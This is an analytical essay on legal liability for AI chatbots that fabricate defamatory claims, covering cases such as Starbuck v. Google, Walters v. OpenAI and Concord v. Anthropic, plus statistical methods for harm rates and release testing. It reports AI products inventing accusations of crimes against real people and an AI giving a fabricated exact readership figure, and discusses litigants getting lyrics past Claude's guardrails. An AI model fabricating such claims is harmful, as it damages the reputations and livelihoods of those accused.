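A defamation claim requires publication, meaning that the statement reached someone other than the person it is about. Publication is difficult to prove when a chatbot writes new text for every user. In Starbuck v. Google, the main question about publication was who had received the outputs.

Robert Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 outputs from its AI products. The outputs, dated from 14 August to 17 October that year, include accusations of sexual assault, a conviction for violating a restraining order, and a shooting. Four place him at the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Starbuck says all 22 are false, and Google has not argued that they are true.

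The subjects recur while the details change, as would be expected if the models were inventing a new story on each run. Any one accusation could then be rare even if serious false accusations in general were common. But the list of outputs does not include the number of questions asked, so it cannot establish how common they were. Twenty-two false answers out of 30 would suggest a very different product from 22 out of 30,000.

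Google argued that the complaint did not identify who had received the outputs or in what circumstances. Starbuck replied that the outputs had reached his children and colleagues, and described two other people who had approached him. One asked whether the assault allegations were true, and the other believed he had taken part in the riot. He also alleged that Google's AI had admitted giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 unique users.

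On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). At this stage the court had to accept the complaint's factual allegations and draw reasonable inferences in Starbuck's favour, so his claim had to be possible but not probable. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe the AI's figure for the number of users while claiming that everything else it said was false. Adams replied that the AI might track its users, might have counted correctly, and might have given the figure without manipulation. The judge also acknowledged that it could be difficult to prove later who received the statements. Starbuck's lawyer accepted that the two people who approached him would have to be named and questioned.

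The figure of 2,843,917 is very weak evidence of readership. A language model has no data on how many people have received a given answer unless the product supplies it, and an exact but invented number is a typical fabrication. A simple test would be to ask the question 20 more times under the same conditions. If the answers ranged from thousands to millions, the figure would be worthless. If they agreed, they could still all be wrong in the same way, so the parties would need to check the figure against Google's logs.

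Google also relied on Walters, but Adams found that case of little help because the Georgia court had ruled after the parties exchanged evidence. That court knew what Riehl had seen, what warnings he had received and how he understood them. The Delaware record did not yet contain evidence of this kind. Delaware law also does not require proof that a reader believed the statement.

A claimant who cannot name anyone who read the accusation could try to prove publication from the harm rate and the number of times users sent the prompt. At a harm rate of 1 in 2,000, there is only about a 10% chance that at least one user received the accusation after 200 requests. That becomes more likely than not after about 1,390 requests, and practically certain at 100,000 requests a month. Tests can supply the rate, but the number of requests normally has to come from the provider. It is uncertain whether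 a court would accept this calculation in place of a witness. Courts can presume that somebody read a newspaper article, but every copy of a newspaper carries the same words, whereas only some responses to the prompt contain the accusation.

### Selective testing

Five genuine summaries accusing Marsh of forgery would prove that the assistant can write the accusation, but a court could not tell how often it does so unless the investigator also disclosed the runs that did not produce it.

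Even the number of attempts can mislead if success decides when testing ends. Suppose the investigator stops at the first accusation and reports a rate of one divided by the number of runs it took. If each run has probability p of producing the accusation, the average reported rate is

−p ln p / (1 − p)

If the true rate is 1 in 2,000, the average reported rate is about 0.38%, or 7.6 times too high. This is because a few investigators happen to get the accusation within the first handful of runs and report very high rates. A court therefore also needs to know how the investigator decided when to stop.

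In Concord v. Anthropic, the parties fought for most of 2025 over whether the music publishers had to disclose their unsuccessful attempts to get song lyrics from Claude. Anthropic first asked for every prompt they had entered, along with the outputs, hidden instructions, temperature settings, dates and times. It argued that the publishers' claims about how easily Claude reproduced lyrics would fail if each success had taken hundreds of attempts. The publishers answered that they had already handed over every prompt they relied on, and that the rest were attorney work product, which is material prepared for litigation that the other side usually cannot demand. They cited Tremblay v. OpenAI, in which a judge of the same court had held that lawyers' prompts to ChatGPT reveal how they think about the case.

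In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen of the US District Court for the Northern District of California sided with the publishers, agreeing that their unused prompts were work product. She found that they had given up some protection by relying on selected results, but that Anthropic's request went far beyond what fairness required, especially as it was not yet clear how the publishers would try to prove that lyrics were easy to get. She left Anthropic free to ask again for more specific information.

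The October order for counts followed from the publishers' plan to show that Claude's guardrails had failed in tests the publishers ran. The order did not require the prompts themselves. The joint statement by Concord Music Group and Anthropic shows that the counts covered both the publishers' investigation and their prompts in the random sample of 5 million.

On 18 December the judge went further and ordered the publishers to produce every prompt that their investigator and client witnesses had submitted after the lawsuit began, along with the outputs. The publishers now planned to call these witnesses to testify that they had got lyrics past the guardrails with prompts that "anyone could do". eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part* (2026) reports the judge's reasoning that this testimony raised the questions of how the successful prompts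 differed from the unsuccessful ones, whether the witnesses had deliberately worked around the guardrails, and whether ordinary users would write such prompts. Anthropic could not properly cross-examine the witnesses on these questions without seeing their failed attempts.

Prompts from before the lawsuit remained protected because the publishers said they would use that investigation mainly to show ease of use and wilfulness, not to dispute how well the guardrails worked. Lawyers' own prompts also stayed protected, except those they drafted and then gave to investigators or client witnesses to use, according to the order as quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision* (2025). A legal team therefore cannot protect a witness's failed tests by writing the prompts itself.

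Treating the two investigations differently makes some statistical sense. One output is enough to prove that a system can produce something, however many attempts it took. A claim that anyone could get the same result is about frequency, and nobody can assess it without seeing the failed attempts too. But ease of use also depends partly on frequency, so counts matter for the earlier investigation as well, and the judge did require them.

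The December order also required the publishers to report positive results, disputed results, successful uses of the guardrails and other non-infringing outputs separately. The parties disagreed about outputs that contained allegedly "hallucinated" lyrics, which Claude might have invented instead of copying. If an investigator made 1,000 attempts, of which 50 were clearly positive and 150 disputed, the success rate would be 5% or 20%, depending on how the court classified the disputed outputs. With separate counts, each side can calculate both rates.

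Counts still don't show how the testing developed. Fifty successes in 1,000 attempts could come from one prompt that works 5% of the time, or from 950 failed attempts with other wordings followed by 50 with a wording that works every time. Telling these apart requires the prompts, in order and with their settings. Someone investigating the Marsh accusation should therefore choose the wording and the number of runs beforehand, and save every output. If the investigator testifies, the other side may well obtain the failures anyway.

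### From test results to ordinary use

Outputs that investigators obtain are hardest to interpret when the legal question concerns what ordinary users received. In Concord, the publishers also accused Anthropic of secondary infringement, meaning responsibility for copying by others, such as Claude's users. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) reports that the court at first dismissed this claim because the publishers' allegations were insufficient to establish infringement by third parties. In October 2025 the court allowed an amended version to proceed because, in Loeb & Loeb's summary, the publishers had plausibly alleged that Anthropic knowingly allowed Claude to output lyrics and benefited financially.

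The blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World notes that the English court in Getty Images v. Stability AI, a case about an image generator, also recognised that outputs obtained by investigators and by real users differ in value as evidence. The blog argues that real users' outputs may be better evidence because an investigator might use extraordinary methods.

The testing method matters more than who typed the prompt. A leading question such as "What crimes did Daniel Marsh commit?" might produce the false forgery accusation in 1 run out of 5, but if users ask it only 10 times a month, it accounts for about 2 false accusations a month. A rate of 1 in 2,000 for a plain request for a summary looks much less dramatic in court, but it is much better evidence of the harm to Marsh because nearly everyone uses that wording.

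A strict preference for real users' outputs would also be hard on people in Marsh's position. A user who receives the accusation has no particular reason to doubt it, and Marsh may never learn that the conversation took place. Copyright owners can search for their own lyrics, but he would have to guess what the assistant had invented. Unless a user contacts him, the evidence of what ordinary users received is in the stored summaries, which the company holds.

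## Deciding who is liable for an occasional error

Suppose the stored summaries show that the assistant falsely accused Daniel Marsh of forgery about 50 times last month. A company that had measured the harm rate could have predicted before the month began that there would be roughly 36 to 64 accusations, but not which runs would produce them. Each summary had a 0.05% chance of containing the accusation, so nobody had a particular reason to doubt the one that lost Marsh a client.

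The company can therefore look blameless or careless, depending on whether a court considers one run or the whole month. Actual malice, which public figures in the US have to prove, concerns what the defendant knew about a particular statement. Negligence concerns the precautions a defendant took, which usually apply to every run. Product liability could fit either view, because it is unclear whether the product is each answer or the assistant as a whole.

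### The three grounds in Walters v. OpenAI

The Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three independent grounds, which Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) lists.

The court first held that the output had no defamatory meaning. Georgia law requires that a reader could reasonably have understood the statement as describing actual facts, and the court concluded that a reasonable reader in Frederick Riehl's position could not have. ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the link and that it had a knowledge cutoff date, and OpenAI's terms warned of errors. Riehl also knew about the real lawsuit, and established within an hour and a half that the summary was false.

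The second ground was lack of fault. Even a private person has to prove at least ordinary negligence, which in Georgia means falling short of what a reasonable publisher with the usual skill and experience would do. Mark Walters offered no evidence of what such a publisher would have done differently. OpenAI's expert gave unrebutted testimony that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. The court also found that Walters was a public figure on gun rights, so he had to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence.

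Finally, the court found no damages. Walters admitted that the output had not harmed him, which defeated any presumption of harm. He could not get punitive damages either, partly because Georgia law required him to ask OpenAI for a correction first and he never did.

The first ground would be harder to apply to Marsh's case. The accusation against him came from a specialised product that had the court papers and gave no sign that anything was wrong. A low harm rate also makes each fabrication more believable. Riehl distrusted ChatGPT because he had seen it invent things before, whereas a lawyer who has read several hundred accurate summaries has good reason to trust the next one. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, notes that if general disclaimers prevent liability, lawsuits of this type are pointless. In *Defamation in the AI Era*, a guide for clients, the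 law firm Quinn Emanuel doubts that courts will go that far while companies market these tools as accurate research assistants.

Actual malice is a much bigger obstacle, because a known harm rate does little to prove it. The Walters court found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that Riehl's output "would probably be false", a phrase Judge Adams quotes in Starbuck v. Google. If 1 in 2,000 summaries contains a false accusation, no single summary is probably false. A company could expect 50,000 false accusations a month among 100 million summaries and still truthfully say that each summary was unlikely to be false. This changes if the company knows that a particular prompt fails in half of its runs, as in the concentrated version of the assistant.

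### A known rate and an affordable fix

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT when it knew the chatbot would invent things. The court answered that no publisher is negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake". Otherwise, it reasoned, a developer that operated a language model would be strictly liable, meaning liable for every error however much care it took.

Under this reasoning, errors alone do not prove negligence. A claimant could still succeed by naming a precaution and showing that it works and that the company could afford it. Walters lost on negligence because he brought no such evidence. Measuring the harm rate is one way to supply it.

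The usual way to set out the argument comes from United States v. Carroll Towing, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size:

B < P × L

Suppose an AI judge can check one of the lawsuit assistant's summaries against the court papers for 1 cent, and a person can do it for $5. With the error rates in the earlier example, the AI judge catches 45 of the 50 false accusations and flags about 545 summaries a month.

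| Precaution | Cost per month | Accusations prevented | Cost of preventing each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI judge checks every summary and people recheck its flags | $3,725 | 45 | $83 |
| People also read the other 99,455 summaries | $497,275 more | 5 more | $99,455 |

If a false accusation of forgery causes a few thousand dollars of harm on average, the company is negligent if it omits the AI judge, but not if it omits the full human review. On these figures, a company that used the judge and still produced 5 false accusations a month would not be negligent, and the people it accused would receive no compensation. The calculation avoids the result that worried the Georgia court.

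The check's catch rate also helps with causation. Since the check would have caught 9 out of 10 such accusations, it would more likely than not have caught this one. That answers a company that skipped the check and objects that it could have missed this accusation.

The law professor Eugene Volokh made a similar argument in *Large Libel Models?*, a 2023 article that compares an AI company to a manufacturer accused of negligent design. One of his examples is a program that invents quotations even though its designers could have added a step to check them.

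One objection is that courts can't easily put a price on reputation, and liability may depend on the figure they choose. Another is that companies can defend themselves by pointing to common practice, as OpenAI did. Goldman observes that this in effect lets a market leader set its own standard, which smaller companies may struggle to meet. Hand rejected common practice as a complete defence in The T.J. Hooper, a 1932 case about tugs without radios, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. But that was not a defamation case, and Georgia's test refers expressly to what members of the profession normally do.

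Companies might also avoid measuring their harm rates for fear of creating evidence against themselves. Ignorance is a poor defence to negligence, which covers what a defendant should have known, especially when a test that would probably reveal the Marsh accusation costs about $300. It is a better defence to a claim of actual malice, which depends on what the defendant believed, although the US Supreme Court has held that deliberately avoiding the truth can count as malice.

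This debate matters less in English law, because a defamation claimant does not have to prove that the publisher was careless. The harder task is to show that the statement caused or was likely to cause serious harm to the claimant's reputation. Inforrm, a media law blog, points out that this may be hard when outputs vary so much between users that few people see any one of them. Marsh could respond by citing the harm rate and the volume of requests, which together imply about 600 readers a year. Inforrm also considers it unsettled who counts as the publisher of a chatbot's statement.

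### What a complaint adds

If Marsh tells the company about the forgery accusation, the company knows of a specific false statement about a named person, not just that its assistant makes mistakes. The error also becomes easier to fix, because a filter for summaries that mention Marsh and forgery affects far fewer answers than a general check.

Quinn Emanuel notes that courts normally judge fault at the moment of publication, so a newspaper's failure to apologise afterwards does not in itself prove what it knew when it went to press. But an assistant writes a new summary on every run, so each false accusation after a complaint is a new statement by a company that has already received a warning.

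Starbuck v. Google tests this theory. Robert Starbuck says he complained publicly to Google and its executives in December 2023 and February 2024, and that Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 outputs in his complaint came after the second letter. Adams, who had not seen the letters, held that these allegations could support actual malice because the letters might have identified the same false statements and reached the people responsible, who might then have chosen to do nothing. At trial, Starbuck will have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the responsible individuals acted with malice, not merely that someone at Google received his complaint.

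Intermittent fabrication makes that harder, because the next accusation may be different. James Keene, a former FBI operative, alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, said in May 2025 that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he says he complained that month and that Google privately apologised for an unknown error. His amended complaint of 14 October 2026 lists later statements, including one in June 2026 that he had a life sentence in North Carolina, one in July calling him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and one in September calling him a "former drug-dealing kingpin".

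The June statement repeats part of what Keene had complained about, so his complaint gave Google clear warning of it. The drug and gun claims are different, and a filter for the word "murder" would not have stopped them. Keene's best argument is that the earlier errors gave Google notice that its system was unreliable about him in general. Google could then have withheld AI summaries for searches on his name, which would have prevented all of the errors. Part of his case survived Google's motion to dismiss in September, but he too has to prove actual malice.

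The number of complaints also understates how often an error occurs. If 1 in 50 recipients reports the accusation against Marsh, 50 false summaries a month will lead to about one complaint a month. A court might reasonably consider the company careless if it closed that complaint after a few reruns that didn't repeat the error.

A German court has gone further than any of the US rulings. ASIS International (2026) reports that two Munich publishing companies sued Google after an AI Overview linked them to fraudulent schemes. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* describes three searches with similar results, the last on 10 February 2026, after the companies had sent a formal legal warning. Richard Connor reports in Deutsche Welle that the court rejected Google's argument that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court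 ordered Google to stop spreading the claims and to pay 80% of the costs. Google said it would appeal.

German law generally allows an order to stop a false statement without proof of fault, so the claimants could avoid the argument about reasonable care. Such an order is hard to obey when the error is intermittent. A company that cut the Marsh accusation from 50 times a month to once would still be repeating the prohibited statement. It would probably have to block the statement with a filter on the product's output.

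### Wolf River Electric's lost contracts

Walters had no losses, so his case could not test how much an AI company might have to pay. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, says it lost customers. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the contractor's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. The state had never sued Wolf River, but according to the complaint, former customers said they had backed out after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices.

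Wolf River sued in a state court in March 2025. Quinn Emanuel says the complaint describes cancelled contracts worth hundreds of thousands of dollars and claims total damages of $110 million to $210 million. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, calls the case much stronger than others of its kind because of the economic losses. The false statement also appeared beside links to sources, which made it look reliable, and its readers were ordinary customers rather than a sceptical journalist.

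No court has yet decided liability in the case. Google moved it to federal court, but on 9 January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan ruled that the company had acted too late and sent it back to the Minnesota court. Quinn Emanuel's guide, from the following months, describes the case as still pre-trial.

The documented cancellations account for less than 1% of the sum claimed. To recover much more, Wolf River would need evidence about customers who never said why they left or never called. Suppose a company normally has 20 cancellations in a season and has 50 in the season when the false statement appears. If nothing else changed, the statement probably caused about 30 of them, so there is a 60% chance that any customer who gave no reason left because of it. A court that treated every such case as proved would compensate the company for 50 contracts instead of 30, so the 30 extra cancellations are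 a better measure of the total loss. Google's logs could show how many people searching for Wolf River received the statement, which would help test whether it could have caused a loss of that size.

Wolf River will need to prove only negligence to recover its actual losses if Minnesota's courts treat it as a private figure. Quinn Emanuel warns that the company may still have to prove actual malice to recover damages without proof of loss if the subject is a matter of public concern. A supposed lawsuit by an attorney general may well be one.

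### A defective output or a defective design

Under product liability, claimants might not have to argue over what a company knew. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of US law that many courts follow, distinguishes manufacturing defects from design defects. A manufacturing defect exists when a product departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care. If one bottle in 2,000 has a crack in the glass, for example, the maker is strictly liable for injuries the bottle causes. A design defect exists when every unit carries a foreseeable risk that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced.

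The false summary resembles the cracked bottle because nobody intended it and it differs from the 1,999 sound ones. Treating it as a manufacturing defect would make the company pay for all 50 accusations a month, including the 5 that no affordable check would catch. The company could then spread the cost over its customers. If each accusation did $3,000 of harm, the company would have to charge $1.50 more per summary.

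Mark Geistfeld's *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2017 law review article, offers some support, by analogy, for strict liability. He argues that a carmaker should be strictly liable when a programming error makes the driving software malfunction. When the software works as intended and the car still crashes, he would ask whether the design was reasonably safe and whether buyers received adequate warnings.

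The manufacturing rule is difficult to apply to the Marsh summary because the software did not depart from its design. The model gave "forged" a probability of 0.0005, and the sampling program selected it at about that rate, as its designers intended. Every copy of the model would do the same. The fault was in the probability itself, which is a property of the design.

Some fabrications would fit the manufacturing rule much better. When Anthropic's service had the token-selection bug that Karvonen and colleagues cite, the running system differed from the one its engineers had designed. Token-DiFR could help a court distinguish a manufacturing defect from a design defect. If the saved text matches the trusted copy's choices, the system worked as designed and the claimant should challenge the design. If the text differs from those choices at the word "forged", a faulty installation is a more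 likely explanation.

To prove a design defect, Marsh would have to compare the assistant's harm rate with that of a practical alternative. Lowering the temperature would make "forged" far rarer, but it could turn an intermittent error on another prompt into a consistent one. Marsh would therefore have to test a sample of the prompts that users send and count every kind of serious error. A final check against the court papers would be a stronger alternative because it can remove accusations without changing how the model writes.

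#### Whether words can be a product

US courts have mostly refused to apply product liability to the content of publications. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two mushroom pickers who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia sued its publisher and lost. The appeals court held that product liability law did not cover the ideas and expression in a book.

A federal court in Florida drew a similar distinction for chatbots in May 2025. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a mother blamed a chatbot app for her son's suicide. The judge allowed product liability claims insofar as they concerned defects in the app, but not the ideas or expression within it. A false accusation is hard to classify under this distinction, because Marsh could say that the app lacked a check against the source documents, while the company could say that he is really objecting to the content of a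 sentence.

Product liability also deals mainly with injury and property damage, whereas Marsh has lost his reputation and perhaps some clients. Strict liability would face a constitutional objection too, because the US Supreme Court held in Gertz v. Robert Welch (1974) that states may not impose defamation liability without fault, at least on matters of public concern. Marsh may therefore find the idea of a design defect most useful for presenting his negligence claim.

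### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

European Union Directive 2024/2853 classes software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. It replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, who are liable for defective products without proof of fault. It does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

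The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that the owner does not use professionally. It does not cover damage to reputation or purely financial loss. Marsh could not use it to recover the value of lost clients, though he might have a claim if the accusation caused a recognised psychiatric illness. He would depend on national defamation law for the damage to his reputation. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made claims based on fault easier to prove.

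The new rules matter more for fabrications that can injure someone. Suppose the same company sells an assistant that summarises medicine leaflets, and 1 summary in 2,000 gives a dangerous dose. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This test does not formally distinguish manufacturing defects from design defects, so a patient would not have to decide whether the defect was in the one summary or in the model's rate of dangerous summaries.

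A 2015 judgment under the old directive suggests that a high failure rate can be enough to show that a product is defective. The EU's Court of Justice held that if a series of pacemakers has an unusually high risk of failure, a court may treat every device in it as defective without proof that the particular device was faulty. An assistant with an unacceptable rate of dangerous answers is a similar case, although its maker would dispute what rate people are entitled to expect.

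It would also argue that the dose was only information. The directive's preamble excludes information, such as the content of media files and e-books, from the definition of a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The patient would answer that a newspaper only carries what its columnist wrote, whereas the software itself produced the wrong dose. Courts have not yet settled whether that difference is enough.

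#### Evidence and presumptions

A claimant often can't prove a harm rate because the company holds the logs. Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. For the leaflet assistant, this could include test results, settings, complaints and a sample of outputs. The court can order only what is necessary and proportionate, and it has to protect trade secrets. A defendant can also ask for evidence from the claimant, which could include failed attempts to reproduce the dose.

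Courts have to presume that a product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence that the court ordered.
- The claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement designed to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use.

If the claimant has established a defect and the harm is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must also presume causation. A broader presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

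If a leaflet gives one dose and the saved summary gives ten times as much, the two together are good evidence of an obvious malfunction, even if the next 5,990 runs are correct. A company that has kept no logs may find it hard to rebut the presumption.

#### National laws

An EU directive requires member states to change their own laws, so a claimant against a private company has to rely on the national law that implements it. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to make those changes. Germany's cabinet approved a bill for a new Product Liability Act in December 2025.

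The directive lets a company escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, but states can restrict this defence under certain conditions, so national laws may differ. The defence would seldom help with fabrication, which developers have known about for years. The old rules still apply to products that were on the market before the deadline. If a provider substantially modifies a model after that date, the model may count as a new product, so frequent updates could bring older services under the new rules.

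### Dividing responsibility among developer, deployer and user

Several parties make choices that affect the harm rate of the lawsuit assistant:

| Choice | Who usually makes it | Possible effect on the Marsh accusation |
|---|---|---|
| The model and its training | Developer | Determines how probable "forged" is |
| Temperature and top-p | Deployer, unless the developer fixes them | Make unlikely words more or less frequent |
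| Hidden instructions | Deployer | Can limit the summary to the court papers, or encourage speculation |
| Search tools and document sources | Deployer or its supplier | Can bring in a page about another Marsh |
| The wording of the question | User | A leading question can raise the rate |
| Passing the answer on | User | Spreads the accusation to new readers |

Investigators can estimate how much a choice mattered by running the same prompts with and without it. Suppose instead that the 50 accusations in 100,000 runs have two main causes. The developer fixes the temperature at 1.0 when it could have allowed 0.8, and the deployer has switched on web search. Tests of the four combinations give these rates per 100,000 runs:

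| | No web search | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.8 | 10 | 15 |
| Temperature 1.0 | 20 | 50 |

Without web search there would have been 20 accusations instead of 50, so web search was necessary for 60% of the 50. Without the higher temperature there would have been 15, so the higher temperature was necessary for 70%. The percentages add up to more than 100% because many accusations needed both. These figures are correct only if neither choice also prevented some accusations.

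Each company's choice was therefore more likely than not a cause of a single accusation. Some US courts have used a similar calculation in toxic-substance cases, asking whether exposure more than doubled the claimant's risk of disease. Neither company can avoid liability by pointing out that the other's choice was also necessary.

Dividing the cost between the developer and the deployer takes another step, because the effect of each company's choice depends on the other's. Raising the temperature adds 10 accusations without web search and 35 with it, an average of 22.5. Turning on web search adds 5 at the lower temperature and 30 at the higher one, an average of 17.5. Economists call these averages Shapley values. The remaining 10 of the 50 accusations occur even at the lower temperature without web search. If the developer is responsible for those 10 because it built the model, its share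 is 32.5 out of 50, or 65%, and the deployer's is 35%.

These shares describe what caused the error but do not establish who was at fault. The temperature of 1.0 may have made other answers more accurate, and web search may have prevented more errors than it introduced. The shares also depend on the settings chosen for comparison. If no reasonable legal assistant could work without web search, the fair comparison might be with a search tool that checks which Marsh a page describes. With 100,000 runs of each combination, the difference between 15 and 20 accusations has a standard error of about 6, so the tests could not reliably show that the two rates differ.

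A court would then consider what each party knew and could control. A deployer that ignored the developer's advice on settings is in a weaker position than one that used the defaults. If the developer changed the model without notice and the harm rate rose, the deployer can reasonably blame the developer for the increase, provided the deployer kept test results from before the change. Contracts between the companies may settle who finally pays, but they do not bind Marsh. Under the EU directive, companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so the injured person can recover the whole amount from any one of them and leave the companies to divide it.

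#### Sources and users

A deployer cannot always blame the pages its search tool retrieved, because an AI summary can be false even when those pages are accurate. In Battle v. Microsoft, Bing's AI summary merged Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. Quinn Emanuel points out that the individual facts were true, but the summary joined them with the word "however" into one false biography. Neither man's web pages contained that biography, so the error came from Bing's combining them. The case went to arbitration in 2024 and may never produce a public ruling on this point.

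The Munich court treated Google's overview as Google's own statement because it found that the overview had combined material from several sources into a structure that no single source contained, and had made several claims that went beyond them. In the US, whose statement the output is also matters under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for content that somebody else provided. Quinn Emanuel considers it unsettled whether that protection extends to AI output. The argument for protection is stronger when an assistant accurately repeats a false web page than when it invents the accusation.

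Users can contribute to an error through the questions they ask. Someone who asked for a fictional story about Marsh can hardly blame the product for inventing one. A leading question about his crimes is different because a deployer can expect people to ask it and can test the answers beforehand.

Users are also responsible for what they do with an answer. A user who forwards the Marsh summary to his clients makes a separate publication and may be liable for it, unlike Riehl, who never published the accusation he received. Quinn Emanuel suggests that fault may be easier to prove against such a user than against the AI company, because the stored conversation can show whether he had reason to doubt the claim. If he asked for the summary three times and only one version mentioned forgery, the other two gave him clear reason to check the court papers before forwarding that version.

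## Setting and testing a limit before release

A company can avoid some of these disputes by deciding before release how often its product may fail, and then testing whether it fails less often than that. The company calculates this limit on the harm rate from the number of harmful outputs it will accept.

### Deriving the limit

Engineers already set requirements for safety-critical computers in this order. They analyse the larger system, such as an aircraft or an industrial plant, and derive from it how rarely the computer may fail (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*). One requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours. At that limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

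For the lawsuit assistant, let N be the number of requests a month, c the share of false accusations that a later check catches, and A the number the company will let through to users each month. The limit on the model's harm rate is then

h ≤ A / (N × (1 − c))

If the assistant handles 100,000 requests a month, a check catches 90% of fabricated accusations, and one a month is allowed through, then the limit is one fabricated accusation per 10,000 requests. The assistant's present rate is 1 in 2,000, five times the limit.

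The severity of the harm determines A. If a false accusation of forgery does $3,000 of harm on average, one a month costs its victims $36,000 a year, and the company has to decide whether the product justifies that harm. A wrong dose from the medicine-leaflet assistant is much worse. Its maker might want less than a 10% chance that even one reaches a patient in a year, which means an expected number of at most 0.105 a year. With the same volume and catch rate, the limit would be about 1 in 1.1 million.

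The limit changes whenever its inputs do. If requests triple, it falls to 1 in 30,000. If the check catches 80% of accusations instead of 90%, twice as many get through and the limit halves. The company should count only checks it has measured. Some lawyers will notice a false accusation themselves, but they are likely to check less carefully as the assistant improves.

A stricter limit can also do harm, because a company can meet any limit by withholding enough answers. Suppose a sound summary is worth $20 to a lawyer, and the assistant withholds everything the AI judge flags without human review. The judge in the earlier example would stop 45 of the 50 accusations and block about 500 sound summaries, a loss of $222 for each accusation prevented. A stricter judge might stop 49 accusations but block 5,000 sound summaries. Each of the four additional accusations would then cost $22,500 to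 prevent, far more than the $3,000 of harm it would do.

The company therefore needs a limit on refusals as well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports safety tests of a model released in September, plots how safely the model handles harmful requests against how helpful it is on legitimate ones. Readers can then see whether the model became safer merely by refusing more.

Human performance is another useful comparison. Littlewood and Strigini note that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce risk if human surgeons often fail at the same task. If paralegals wrongly accuse someone in 1 out of 5,000 summaries, an AI assistant that does so in 1 out of 10,000 would halve the number of wrongful accusations, provided that lawyers did not order more summaries.

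### From a limit to a pass or fail

The simplest test requires a long series of runs without a single accusation. By the rule of three, about 30,000 such runs put the 95% upper bound on the accusation rate at 1 in 10,000. The exact number is 29,956, the smallest n for which 0.9999ⁿ is at most 0.05, so an assistant exactly at the limit would have a 5% chance of passing.

This test rejects many products that meet the limit. An assistant with a rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 29,956 clean runs (0.99995 to the power of 29,956). The company would send it back for repairs nearly four times out of five.

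An acceptance test can mistakenly reject a good product or accept a bad one. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calls the probability of the first mistake α and the probability of the second β. If the test requires 29,956 clean runs, an assistant exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of being accepted (β), and one that fabricates half as often has a 78% chance of being rejected (α).

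The company can reduce α without raising β by allowing a few failures and running a longer test. For each number of allowed failures r, it chooses the number of runs n so that an assistant exactly at the limit would have r failures or fewer only 5% of the time. The binomial formula gives these results, with costs at 5 cents a run:

| Failures allowed | Runs | Cost | Chance of passing at 1 in 20,000 | Chance of passing at 1 in 100,000 |
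|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | $1,500 | 22% | 74% |
| 2 | 63,000 | $3,150 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 105,000 | $5,250 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 170,000 | $8,500 | 77% | almost 100% |
| 17 | 255,000 | $12,750 | 90% | almost 100% |

The test must allow at least 17 failures to give the assistant with a failure rate of 1 in 20,000 at least a 90% chance of passing. The length of the test depends mostly on how far the product's failure rate is below the limit. An assistant with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 92% chance of passing a test of about 47,000 runs that allows one failure. Engineers who want a short test should therefore aim for a failure rate well below the limit.

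A tester can stop as soon as the 18th failure appears, because the assistant can no longer pass. The present version fails on 1 in 2,000 runs, so it would typically reach that point after about 36,000 runs.

The 5% is the chance that a product at the limit passes, not the chance that a product that has passed is over the limit. Suppose a company tests 100 versions, of which 90 are barely over the limit and 10 are at half of it. With no failures allowed, about 4.5 of the bad versions and 2.2 of the good ones pass, so two-thirds of the versions that pass are over the limit. With 17 failures allowed, about 4.5 bad and 9 good versions pass, so a third are over the limit.

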